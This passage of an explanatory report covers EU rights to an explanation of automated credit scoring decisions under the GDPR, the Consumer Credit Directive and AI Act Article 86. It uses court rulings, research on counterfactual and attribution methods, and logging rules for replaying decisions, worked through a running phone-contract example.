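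The supplier in the example therefore could not refuse the applicant's request by calling its formula a secret. It would have to show the formula to the authority, whose staff are bound to confidentiality, and the authority could order the supplier to disclose the effect of the missed payment while keeping the rest secret. This is a sensible compromise because it protects the formula from competitors and still lets someone check it. But it depends on the applicant being willing to pursue the matter. CK won a final ruling in October 2019 over a contract worth 120 euros a year, and the Court of Justice did not decide what that ruling required until more than five years later.

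### Orders against credit agencies

The Court of Justice interprets EU law but leaves national courts to apply it, so the Vienna court still had to specify what information D&B had to give CK. Other bodies began to use the Court of Justice's judgment almost immediately. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that the order of May 2025 gave a credit agency four weeks to explain the logic of its automated decisions and state its purposes for processing the data in sufficiently specific terms. The agency had earlier claimed that it held no specific scoring data about the person, but this proved untrue during the proceedings.

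Another agency, KSV1870, lost twice in 2025. In August, the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the agency must explain the scoring procedures it had actually applied, according to PPC Land's *German court says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. The same article covers a German ruling that the data protection authority had to act on SCHUFA's failure to explain, but could choose how.

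The second KSV1870 case concerned an energy contract. The respondents in the Datenschutzbehörde's decision (2025) were KSV1870 and an energy company that traded as Unsere Wasserkraft. The privacy organisation noyb (2025), which represented the customer, reports that the fully automated rating kept the customer from getting the contract. The authority found the rating unlawful and barred KSV1870 from assessing the customer in this way without consent. It also reprimanded both companies for lack of transparency and told them to explain their decisions comprehensibly.

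None of the exceptions in Article 22 applied to KSV1870 because, as datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* explains, it had no contract with the customer, no legal authorisation and no consent. The energy company made a second automated decision when it accepted or rejected customers based on the score, but the authority agreed that this was necessary for entering into a contract. In the running example, the supplier and the phone company would therefore each have to justify and explain its own step.

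The order against KSV1870 went further than the Court of Justice had towards requiring agencies to trace the factors behind a score. According to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*, the agency had to disclose the mathematical and statistical principles of its scoring, the influence of individual pieces of data on the result, and the possible effects on contracts. It had four weeks to do so in terms an average person could understand. An agency could hardly show the influence of individual pieces of data just by listing its factors.

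In June 2026, Austria's highest administrative court limited who can demand such an explanation (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and he later asked the credit agency to explain the logic behind it. The lower court ordered an explanation because the agency's customers generally relied on its scores. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that decision because the lower court had not established that anyone had actually made an automated decision about the man, and the mere possibility was not enough.

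This restriction isn't obvious from the GDPR, which requires information about the logic "at least" for decisions under Article 22 and so leaves room for a wider duty. The restriction doesn't affect CK or the applicant in the example, who were both refused. But a person who discovers a low score before applying for anything can see the data and the score but has no right to an explanation. Someone who has been refused also needs evidence that the score decided the outcome, and usually only the company that refused them has it.

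### Uber and Ola drivers

Courts had ordered explanations before the two Luxembourg rulings. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud and said that employees had reviewed each case. The court held that Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was more than symbolic. The deactivations therefore counted as automated decisions, and Uber had to explain them.

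The drivers also wanted to know how the software affected their daily work. The court ordered Uber to explain how it used their data to set fares and match them with passengers. Ola had to explain the fraud probability scores and earnings profiles that helped allocate rides. The court did not accept the companies' arguments about trade secrets as an excuse. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had still not properly explained its deactivation of two drivers, and ordered it to pay 584,000 euros in penalties.

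The court was willing to treat the systems that set fares and allocate rides as significantly affecting drivers. Each fare or ride matters little by itself, but a driver may receive dozens a day, and their income depends on the combined result. The ruling also helps the phone company's applicant, because an employee's signature on the refusal would not prove that a human made the decision. The company would have to show what the employee looked at and whether they could have reached a different conclusion.

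Three weeks earlier, the Advocate General advising the Court of Justice in the SCHUFA case had proposed that such explanations should include sufficiently detailed reasons for a certain result, along with general information on the factors and their weight at an aggregate level. The Court's later wording in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* omits weights and puts more emphasis on what happened to the particular person's data.

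### The newer rights in credit and AI law

The GDPR leaves out many decisions in which a person relies on a score after seriously considering it. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225) also covers such decisions in consumer credit. Since 20 November 2026, it has applied when a lender's assessment of creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. The consumer can ask the lender for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance for the decision. The consumer can also express their view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Because this is a directive, consumers rely on the national laws that implement it.

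The directive excludes agreements for continuing services that the customer pays for in instalments while receiving them, such as an ordinary monthly phone tariff. But if the contract includes a handset that the applicant pays off over two years, the handset part may well count as credit. The applicant would then have a right to an explanation of the creditworthiness check, even if an employee made the final decision. If a lender refuses credit because of a database entry, the directive also requires it to tell the consumer which database it consulted and what categories of data it considered. An applicant whose file wrongly includes someone else's missed payment would probably find this more useful than any explanation of the formula.

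Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of high-risk AI systems. In practice, it will matter from December 2027. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt, and other EU or national laws can create further exceptions. The European Commission's page *Article 86* contains the text with the 2026 amendments.

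| | GDPR, Article 15 with Article 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Solely automated decision with significant effects | Creditworthiness check that involves automated processing | Decision based on a high-risk system's output, with significant effects that the person considers harmful |
| Who must explain | Controller, including a score supplier whose client draws strongly on the score | Lender | Deployer |
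| Content | Logic, significance and likely consequences | Assessment, logic and risks, and effect on the decision | Role of the system and main elements of the decision |
| Related rights | Human intervention, own view and challenge where the decision rests on contract or consent | Own view and review of the decision | Complaint to a market surveillance authority under Article 85 |
| Main limits | Balancing against trade secrets and other people's rights | Only consumer credit | Exempt systems, exceptions in other laws, and no overlap with other EU rights |
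| For the phone company's applicant | Applies now | Applies if the contract includes credit, such as for a handset | Applies once the scoring system falls under the high-risk rules |

The last limit on Article 86 is the subsidiarity clause in its third paragraph, under which the article applies "only to the extent" that EU law doesn't already provide the same right elsewhere. If the phone company's software refuses people automatically, the applicant has a right to an explanation under the GDPR, and Article 86 adds little or nothing. If an employee weighs the score together with other information, the GDPR right may not apply, and Article 86 can provide a right to an explanation instead. For credit, the directive may already provide that right.

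Article 86 could still apply where another right overlaps with it only in part. A lender might explain its creditworthiness assessment without saying how its employee used the AI system's recommendation. The applicant could then argue that no other law entitles them to that information. Courts have not yet decided how similar another right must be to displace Article 86.

### Broad and narrow readings of Article 86

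In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act should cover the system's purpose, the specific data and other inputs it used, how it used them and how it reached the outcome. BEUC also wants the explanation to help people discover breaches of the Act, such as biased data, poor validation or a lack of human oversight, because otherwise they could not make proper use of their right to complain. It says companies should explain significant decisions without waiting for a request and, if they think they owe no explanation, give their reasons within a short time.

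BEUC bases much of its argument on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The Court of Justice defined the GDPR right by asking what people need in order to exercise their other rights, and BEUC applies the same method to the AI Act, which also uses the word "meaningful". This approach has some support in recital 171 of the Act, under which the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

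A deployer's lawyer could read the article much more narrowly. It doesn't mention a system's logic, its training data or the weight of any factor. The "role" of the AI system could mean only whether it made a recommendation and whether an employee followed it. The "main elements" are those of the decision, and in the example they might be a score of 30 and a threshold of 50. On this reading, the phone company could tell the applicant only that a credit scoring system rated them below its usual limit. The article also puts the duty to explain on the deployer, which may know nothing about the model. It gives people a right to "obtain" explanations, which suggests that they have to ask.

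The narrow reading makes the explanation almost useless to the applicant, because knowing that a low score led to the refusal doesn't help anyone decide whether to contest it. It is also hard to call such a statement meaningful. The phone company can overcome its own ignorance of the reasons by requiring the supplier to send the main ones with each score. But BEUC reads too much into the article when it expects an explanation of one decision to reveal whether the developer validated its data. A single refusal rarely provides evidence of that, and the article doesn't require it. The most convincing interpretation is that the main elements of a decision include the factors that decided it, while investigating the system is a job for the authorities.

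BEUC wants the EU to issue guidelines on these questions and to consider changing the law if the guidelines don't work. It also accepts that, under the subsidiarity clause, Article 86 will not apply where the GDPR explanation does, which limits what its broad reading could achieve.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but has not yet changed the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. A separate proposal, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), would rewrite Article 22. It would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. The three conditions would remain contract, legal authorisation and consent, but an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

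This would remove an argument that the phone company's applicant can use today, that automation is convenient but not necessary because the company could easily have an employee read applications. The applicant would keep the right to an explanation and to human intervention. But the proposal would let companies refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes unrelated to data protection, and a company might accuse an applicant who wants evidence for a lawsuit of such abuse.

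EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the Commission was abandoning a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states seem to have had doubts too. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text in the Council no longer appeared to contain the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), and negotiations between the institutions can start only after that. Until they agree, the present Article 22 applies.

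Britain has already gone further. Rijo notes that in February 2026 it replaced its version of Article 22 with rules that permit significant automated decisions as long as companies provide safeguards. Stricter limits remain for special categories of data, such as health information.

### Letters to the applicant

The differences are easier to see in what the applicant would receive. Before anyone calculates a score, Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require only a general notice. The phone company could write:

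> We decide automatically whether to offer you a contract. A credit agency calculates a score from your income, missed payments and time at your address. Missed payments lower the score, especially if you moved less than two years ago. We refuse applicants who score below 50.

After the refusal, the applicant can ask the supplier for an explanation under Article 15. A good answer would combine the data with a few variations:

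> Your score is 30. We used an income of 28,000 euros, one missed payment and one year at your current address. The missed payment mattered most, and without it you would have scored 50. It lowered your score by 20 points instead of 10 because you moved less than two years ago. With two years at your address you would have scored 42, and with an income of 30,000 euros you would have scored 32. The enclosed copy of your data shows which company reported the missed payment. If it isn't yours, we will correct the record.

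This letter omits the formula, but it covers all three factors and gives the applicant something to check. The phone company would have to add that it refused the contract automatically because 30 is below 50, and that the applicant can ask an employee to reconsider.

If the contract included credit for a handset, the phone company would owe a further explanation under the national law that implements Article 18(8). It would have to mention the risks of the automated assessment:

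> We used an automated score to help assess your ability to repay the price of the handset. You scored 30 and we require 50, mainly because of one missed payment. The score can be wrong if your file contains another person's debts, and it doesn't reflect why you missed a payment. You can tell us about your circumstances, and an employee will review both the assessment and our refusal.

Article 86 would be most useful if an employee had made a real decision with the score as one consideration. Once the article applies to the scoring system, the company could write:

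> An employee decided on your application after seeing a credit score of 30 from an AI system, together with your application form. The employee could have accepted you despite the score, but found nothing in the form that outweighed it. The score was low mainly because of one missed payment and your recent move.

On the narrow reading of Article 86, the company could leave out the last sentence. The applicant would then know that the score had determined the outcome, but would have to ask the supplier about the missed payment.

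## Whether computed explanations do what the law asks of them

The Court of Justice based the right to an explanation on people's ability to contest automated decisions. An explanation that an applicant can read but can't use to challenge a mistaken refusal would therefore fail its purpose. Methods for tracing factors mostly have other uses, such as helping developers find faults or telling people how to get a better result next time.

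Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two things that a refused applicant might want. An applicant who accepts that the refusal is correct may want *recourse*, which means learning what to change, for instance to earn 48,000 euros and apply again. An applicant who suspects that the refusal is wrong may want *contestability*, which concerns evidence that could overturn it, such as proof that the missed payment belongs to someone else. Researchers have developed recourse in great detail, with formal definitions and software, but have done far less on contestability.

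### Two ways for a refusal to be wrong

The phone company wants customers who pay their bills. Let y = 1 for an applicant who would pay and y = 0 for one who wouldn't. A decision is *normatively correct* if it matches y. "Normative" here refers only to the company's own aim, whether or not anyone else approves of it.

Nobody can observe y on the day of the application, so the company has to rely on probabilities. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with the factors x would pay, and let τ be the lowest probability the company is willing to risk. A decision is *epistemically correct* if it follows from the true factors and the true probability:

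d(x) = 1 (accept) if p(x) > τ, and 0 (refuse) otherwise

The company knows neither of these for certain. It has a model's estimate p̂ and the data in its files, x̃, which may contain mistakes. Its actual decision is

d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise

The applicant has epistemic grounds to contest the refusal if d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x), and normative grounds if d̂(x̃) ≠ y. A refusal can be right in one sense and wrong in the other. If 60% of people like the applicant would pay and the company requires 80%, refusing them all is epistemically correct but normatively wrong for the 60% who would pay.

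These definitions hold the company only to its own standards, so they leave out objections that 80% is too strict and objections about discrimination. Freiesleben and colleagues defend this as practical, since most disputes never reach a court and a company can't easily dismiss an argument based on principles it already accepts.

### Errors somewhere near the applicant

Legal scholars have hoped that people could find mistakes by comparing an explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues tried this on a public dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants. Their decision tree was a poor model, classifying about 68% of test cases correctly when approving everybody would have been correct for about 70%. It refused someone who had asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight. Few lenders would believe that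 borrowing more makes a person safer, so the model has evidently learned something wrong. But the applicant can't conclude that the refusal was wrong, because the mistake might be the acceptance at 1,382.

The paper's first theorem makes this precise for counterfactuals. Let x be the applicant and x′ a very similar person whom the model treats differently. Suppose common sense is right that both should get the same decision, so d(x) = d(x′). Then

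d̂(x) ≠ d(x) or d̂(x′) ≠ d(x′)

The proof is that if both actual decisions were correct, they would be the same, but a counterfactual by definition gets a different decision. At least one of the two decisions is therefore wrong, though the proof does not show which.

The phone company's formula produces such a conflict. A second applicant has an income of 36,000 euros, one missed payment and 23 months at the same address. The score is just under 40, so the company refuses. A month later the score would be exactly 50, and the company would accept. One month probably doesn't make anybody ten points more reliable, but the company could agree and respond by refusing the applicant in both cases.

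A slightly adapted example from the paper shows that the refused person may have no case. The threshold for acceptance is 50%. The applicant's true probability of paying is 20% and a similar person's is 26%, but the model doubles both, to 40% and 52%. It correctly refuses the applicant and wrongly accepts the other person, so the counterfactual reveals an error that favours the other person.

The result for LIME is weaker still. If LIME's line slopes the wrong way and fits the model well enough, some of the model's probabilities for nearby cases must be wrong, but these errors may not change any decision. A third method, Anchors, looks for a short rule, such as "one missed payment and under two years at the address", under which the model almost always gives similar people the same decision. If this rule overlaps enough with a good reason to accept people, the model has decided some nearby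 case wrongly, though again not necessarily the applicant's.

All three results assume that common sense is correct, but it is often wrong. For example, a lender may properly refuse a 17-year-old and accept an otherwise identical 18-year-old. The theorems also cover only what an explanation can prove. A strange explanation may still be evidence of an error, though Freiesleben and colleagues consider it very weak evidence because most models are wrong somewhere.

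### Evidence that can overturn the refusal

The paper identifies three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. The simplest is evidence that the data is wrong. If someone else with the same name missed the payment, the applicant's true score is 50 and the refusal is no longer justified. This argument assumes the model is correct and changes only the data, so the company could dispute it only by questioning the model it uses for everyone.

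The applicant succeeds only because the company accepts a score of exactly 50. If the company required more than 50, as the formal definition does, it would correct the file and still refuse the applicant. The applicant therefore needs to know both what the mistake is and what result the corrected data would produce. Freiesleben and colleagues propose *what-if access*, which would let people run the model on a limited number of inputs of their choice.

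Factor tracing is useful here mainly as a guide to where to look. An applicant with three facts on file can check all of them without an explanation. But when a file has several hundred entries, a trace that puts the missed payment at the top could save the applicant days of work.

Suppose the data are right, and the applicant did miss a payment and did move a year ago. The trace shows that the combination lowered the score by an extra 10 points. It doesn't show whether recent movers who have missed a payment leave more bills unpaid than other people. Checking that requires the records of past customers. Even if the applicant showed that the extra deduction was unjustified, the score without it would be 40, which is still not enough.

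The second kind of evidence comes from other models. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*. Suppose the supplier trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 accept. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong. In general,

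P(d̂ ≠ d) ≥ min{P(d̂ = 1), P(d̂ = 0)}

where the probabilities are taken over the choices that could have gone differently in training. This assumes that the data are correct and that the company has no good reason to prefer the model it happened to use.

Such disagreement probably should not overturn a refusal by itself. The smaller of two shares cannot exceed one half, so the bound can't show that the refusal is more likely wrong than right. In this example, most of the models also refuse the applicant. The applicant would have a much better case if 70 of the models had accepted and the company had happened to pick one of the other 30.

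The third kind is *overruling evidence*, which is relevant facts that the model never considered. The applicant might have paid rent on time for ten years, but the formula gives no points for that. Formally, additional facts E overrule the original factors X if the correct decision based on X and E together differs from the correct decision based on X alone. The paper supports this with the philosophical principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence, and with a proof that, with the best possible models, using more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions.

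That proof needs a threshold of 50%. Suppose the company requires 80%, and every applicant appears to have an 85% chance of paying. It accepts them all and is wrong about 15 applicants in 100. New evidence then divides them into two equal groups, one with a 95% chance of paying and the other with 75%. The company now refuses the second group and is wrong about 40 applicants in 100, most of them people who would have paid. It still prefers this result, because a threshold of 80% implies that an unpaid contract costs it four times as much as a lost customer. More evidence serves the company's aims on average, but it doesn't always reduce mistaken refusals.

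An applicant who brings good evidence can still benefit if someone is willing to look at it. The supplier has no model that includes rent, so the applicant has to persuade an employee that ten years of paying rent on time outweighs one missed bill.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR arguably provides rights to all this evidence. That is convincing for overruling evidence, because the right to express one's point of view would mean little if nobody had to consider new facts. The argument is weak for the other kinds. The Court of Justice suggested that a company might explain how different data would have changed the result, but that requires much less than letting people query the model, and less still than training 100 models to see how many agree. Trade secrets are also a problem, because the scores from a few well-chosen queries could reveal the formula, just as other applicants'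 scores could. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge these burdens, and reply that a company unable to support a challenge perhaps shouldn't automate the decision.

### Enough evidence for a second look

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, require less. They define contestability as giving a person information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked, and they count demands for review as well as for reversal. The evidence only has to be enough to trigger a review, not to overturn the decision. By this standard, the applicant refused at 23 months might well have a case, since one can accept the theorem about counterfactuals and still think that an odd explanation warrants a review.

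Under the GDPR, a company that relies on the contract exception must provide human intervention on request, so the phone company's applicant needs no evidence to get it. The evidence matters afterwards, when the employee has to decide whether to change the outcome.

Both papers conclude that a single counterfactual is a poor way to find incorrect data. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records wrongly show too much debt for her income. A counterfactual exposes the mistake only if it happens to mention her debt-to-income ratio. Showing her the file is easier and more reliable.

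A counterfactual can be more useful when the data are correct but the general pattern doesn't fit the person. In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at risk of chronic fatigue because he is a vegan, and vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. His disorder is overruling evidence in Freiesleben's sense, and he learns which assumption to challenge from the counterfactual about his diet. To challenge it, he also needs to know about iron, anaemia and his own disorder, which is a lot to ask of a patient.

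The clearest disagreement is over discrimination. Huang and Grote argue that "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" can be enough to contest a rejection, even if it isn't the main reason or the smallest change that would have led to an interview. Under Freiesleben and colleagues' definitions, the same rejection could be epistemically correct if race predicted the outcome in the data. They accept that people can also contest decisions on ethical grounds, but leave those grounds to other research. Huang and Grote's wider view is better for legal purposes, because the law forbids basing decisions on some factors however well they predict.

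Even the wider view requires someone to find the right counterfactual. A model might reject a black woman, a white woman and a black man with the same qualifications, but accept a white man who has them too. Only a test that changes both the woman's race and her sex reveals this. With ten attributes that the law might forbid using, there are 1,023 combinations to test. Factors may also act indirectly. The phone company's formula doesn't contain nationality, so changing the applicant's nationality doesn't change the result, even if the points for years at an address disadvantage immigrants.

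Huang and Grote therefore want people to choose and test several counterfactuals of their own, with the help of a case worker who knows the model and the law. This resembles what-if access, but Freiesleben and colleagues mostly assume that both sides want the correct decision, while Huang and Grote assume that the two sides are adversaries and that a company may select whichever counterfactual is least damaging. The phone company is somewhere in between. It loses money by refusing a reliable customer, but one phone contract doesn't pay for much of a case worker's time.

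### Scoring the methods against the law

Other researchers have started from the legal texts and looked for methods that fit. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025) observe that most research on explanation methods focuses on technical measures rather than legal compliance. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) derived requirements from data protection law, product safety and liability, and the fiduciary duties of people who manage others' affairs. Each field required different properties, and existing methods did not fully meet any field's requirements. The main weaknesses were the correctness of the explanations and the lack of confidence estimates for them.

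Sovrano and colleagues made such a comparison numerically for the AI Act. From 30 surveys covering over 100 methods, they kept the ten methods that appeared in at least ten surveys and rated each from 1 to 5 on seven properties. A lawyer on the team worked out which properties each article of the Act requires. In the lawyer's reading, Article 86 requires an explanation to name the factors that mattered and no others, stay stable, resist manipulation to some extent, and be short. The team then averaged the ratings within three groups of properties (faithfulness, robustness and complexity) and averaged the three group scores.

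| Duty in the AI Act | What needs explaining | Highest scores out of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 86: explanation to an affected person | One decision, afterwards | SHAP 0.80; Anchors 0.68; RuleSHAP, CEM and DiCE 0.67 |
| Articles 13 and 14: instructions and human oversight | The system and single outputs, before and after use | SHAP 0.84; RuleSHAP 0.70; PDP 0.65 |
| Article 11: technical documentation | The system as a whole, in advance | SHAP 0.76; RuleSHAP 0.73; PDP 0.70 |

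RuleSHAP uses SHAP to extract if-then rules, CEM and DiCE search for small changes to one person's data, and PDP plots the average effect of a factor across everyone. PDP is missing from the first row because an average can't explain one decision. Anchors, CEM and DiCE can't be included in the last row because they need an actual case to explain.

Varying the legal weights by up to 0.2 left the rankings unchanged, but that test didn't vary the ratings, and changing a single rating can change the rankings. Anchors comes second under Article 86 despite having the lowest possible rating for stability, because its 5 for brevity counts as a whole group. With a 4 for brevity, its score would be 0.61 and it would fall to fifth. Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't prove compliance and that the ratings only compare these ten methods with each other.

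The scores also don't measure whether an explanation helps anyone contest a decision. Suppose the supplier uses SHAP, the top-ranked method, with the reference applicant who has five years at one address. SHAP then attributes −15 points to the missed payment. An applicant who knows that the payment belongs to someone else would naturally add 15 to 30, get 45, and conclude that correcting the mistake is pointless. But the corrected score is 50. Although the attribution is a correct Shapley value, it would discourage a complaint that would succeed. A counterfactual from the lower-ranked DiCE could have shown the applicant that a clean record was enough.

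Lawyers seem to judge such explanations by their usefulness. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) surveyed legal scholars about several methods and then interviewed them. The scholars found shortcomings in how understandable the explanations were, what information they contained and how well they helped people exercise their rights. The scholars' views on whether an explanation was lawful were closely connected to this last point. The researchers couldn't say that any method they presented complied with the GDPR. This was a focus study of expert opinion and not a ruling, but the scholars' reasoning resembles that of the Court of Justice.

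### Justification in place of explanation

Some lawyers think the search for a better explanation method is a mistake. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. Górski argues that explanation methods describe how a decision was reached, but consumers need a defence of it that sets out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument connecting them to the outcome.

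Górski compares the lender to a judge. Nobody expects a judgment to describe the judge's mood, and people would learn little if it did. But a judge who relied on an expert witness can't just write that the expert decided, and a bank that relies on a credit agency should likewise give its own reasons. Górski finds support in the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires an explanation of the significance and effects of automated processing as well as its logic. He also cites studies, some of them his own, in which people without a background in machine learning, including lawyers, didn't know how to interpret the output of methods like LIME and SHAP. On this view, giving consumers technical explanations satisfies the rules only formally.

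Much of this is right. An applicant can't do much with "−15", and no attribution can justify the deduction for recent movers. The same directive limits creditworthiness checks to relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances". If the phone contract counts as credit, the company has to argue that time at an address is such a circumstance, and it can't get that argument from the model.

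But a sound justification can conceal how a decision was made. Suppose a model accepts citizens who have missed one payment and refuses foreigners who have missed one. The company writes to a foreign applicant that it refused them because of a missed payment, and that people who miss bills tend to miss more. The letter could be entirely true, and a judge might well find it reasonable, but it doesn't mention nationality, so the applicant has no reason to ask about it. Running the model again with only the nationality changed would show that the refusal depended on it. Górski himself mentions that an explanation can reveal age discrimination by a model, and that people can use this in court.

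The comparison with judges also leaves out much of what makes a judge's reasons acceptable. The parties to a trial know what evidence the court has seen, can dispute it before the judgment, and can usually appeal. An applicant refused by software learns about the missed payment only after the refusal, if at all. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from the case data and the output of explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to support them. Without a check against the actual computation, this would mostly make it easier to produce convincing reasons unrelated to the refusal.

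*An Uninterpretable Right* is more pessimistic than Górski. It calls rights to an explanation a reassuring but misleading response to a deep mismatch between legal and machine reasoning. The mismatch matters less for the simplest disputes. For example, a person can see that a payment belongs to someone else without reconciling the two kinds of reasoning.

The Court of Justice requires companies to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", which rules out reasons that someone composed without looking at the computation. It doesn't stop a company from adding a justification, and the two work best in that order. The phone company would first establish which factors decided the refusal, and then defend its use of those factors:

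> We deducted an extra 10 points because you missed a payment and moved less than two years ago. Of our past customers in that position, 18% left bills unpaid, compared with 9% of those who had missed a payment but had not moved.

The applicant could now dispute the comparison as well as the data, but only someone with access to the customer records could check the 18%.

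## Records that let a decision be reconstructed

Companies can explain a past refusal only as well as their records allow. If the applicant complains eight months later, the supplier has to establish which data the model received, which version was running and where the record of the missed payment came from. The phone company has to show that its threshold was 50 on the day of the refusal.

### A log entry for the score of 30

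A *log* is a file to which software adds an entry whenever a certain kind of event happens. Two companies contributed to the refusal, so each has part of the record. Put together, the two parts might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| Request number | 7F3A-0192 | Both |
| Time of the score | 1 December 2026, 14:02:11 | Supplier |
| Income | 28,000 euros, from the application form | Supplier |
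| Missed payments | 1, from payment register entry 99-1307, read at 14:02:09 | Supplier |
| Time at address | 1 year, from the application form | Supplier |
| Model | Version 3.1, fingerprint 9c41e07b | Supplier |
| Configuration | Income in thousands of euros, no missing values filled in | Supplier |
| Output | 30 | Both |
| Threshold | 50, under the credit policy of 2 March 2026 | Phone company |
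| Decision | Refusal, automatic | Phone company |
| Human action | None | Phone company |
| Notice | Refusal emailed at 14:02:40 | Phone company |

To replay the decision, the supplier loads version 3.1 and checks its fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the model file and changes if anyone alters the file. It enters the three stored values with the same configuration and compares the result with 30. The phone company then compares 30 with the stored threshold. If everything matches, the companies have shown that this data and this rule lead to a refusal.

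The fingerprint is necessary because different rules can produce the same result. Suppose version 3.2 deducts 20 points for a missed payment and has no joint deduction for recent movers. It gives this applicant 50 − 2 − 20 + 2 = 30, as version 3.1 does, but the two versions give different scores to someone with a missed payment and five years at one address.

A supplier could also rewrite its log after a complaint. Software can make this detectable by storing a fingerprint of each entry in the next one, so that an altered entry no longer matches its stored fingerprint. The supplier could still recalculate all the later fingerprints unnoticed, unless it regularly deposits the latest one with someone outside the company.

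Register entry 99-1307 is probably the most valuable item for the applicant, because it leads to the company that reported the missed payment. The log doesn't show whether the missed payment was the applicant's, why the formula awards two points for each year at an address, or why recent movers lose an extra ten. A replay applies the same deductions whether or not anyone ever had a good reason for them. Buscemi and colleagues accordingly classify tamper-evident audit trails as a control on an organisation's processes rather than a test of how the system behaves.

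### What breaks a replay

Replay fails most easily when the log contains a reference to the data instead of the data itself. If the entry held only the applicant's customer number, the supplier would have to query the payment register again. If the register had since deleted the mistaken payment, the model would now return 50, and nobody could show from the log why it had returned 30 in December.

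Replaying a decision also requires the version of the model that made it. A supplier that retrains its model every month and overwrites the old file can't replay a decision from the previous spring. A company that rents a language model depends on the vendor to keep the old version available, and even that version can give a different answer to the same input. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, list this randomness and AI's dependence on data among the reasons it is unusually hard to standardise.

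Even a model with no deliberate randomness can give slightly different results on different machines. Computers round decimal numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits. In the usual number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. The difference rarely matters, but if the cutoff is 50, an applicant who is accepted with a score of 50 on one machine could be refused with 49.9999999 on another.

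Nobody can replay an employee's final decision, but the log can record who opened the file, for how long, and whether they changed the outcome. An entry showing that an employee confirmed a refusal after four seconds would be good evidence that the review was a formality. But if the employee pasted the application into a chatbot on a private phone, the company's log won't show it. The EU's own institutions have a similar problem. In *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use* (2026), the European Ombudsman asks the Commission for more accountability and transparency in how outside experts use AI when they evaluate projects for EU funds.

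### What the AI Act requires companies to record

The AI Act's record-keeping duties will apply to credit scoring from December 2027. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must serve to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or may have changed substantially, and to help the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor it in use. The level of traceability must be "appropriate to the intended purpose".

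Only one kind of system gets a fixed list of contents. Remote biometric identification compares people's faces or other bodily features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. For these systems, the log must contain at least

- the start and end of each period of use,
- the reference database,
- the input data that led to a match, and
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

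If police stop someone because a station camera matched them to a watchlist, the Act requires logs that show which image produced the match and who confirmed it. It doesn't require the same detail for credit scoring. A scoring system could arguably comply by logging errors, version changes and unusual inputs, without keeping the income and missed payments used to calculate each score.

Articles 19 and 26 govern how long companies keep the logs, and Articles 11 and 18 cover the documents that describe the system as a whole.

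| Article | Who | What | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 18, with Annex IV | Provider | Technical documentation | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| 19 | Provider | Automatic logs under its control | 6 months |
| 26 | Deployer | Automatic logs under its control | 6 months |

The six months are a minimum. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially data protection law, can change it. A log of incomes and unpaid bills contains personal data, which the GDPR doesn't allow companies to keep for longer than they need it. Removing the names would help with privacy but would also make it impossible to find the applicant's entry.

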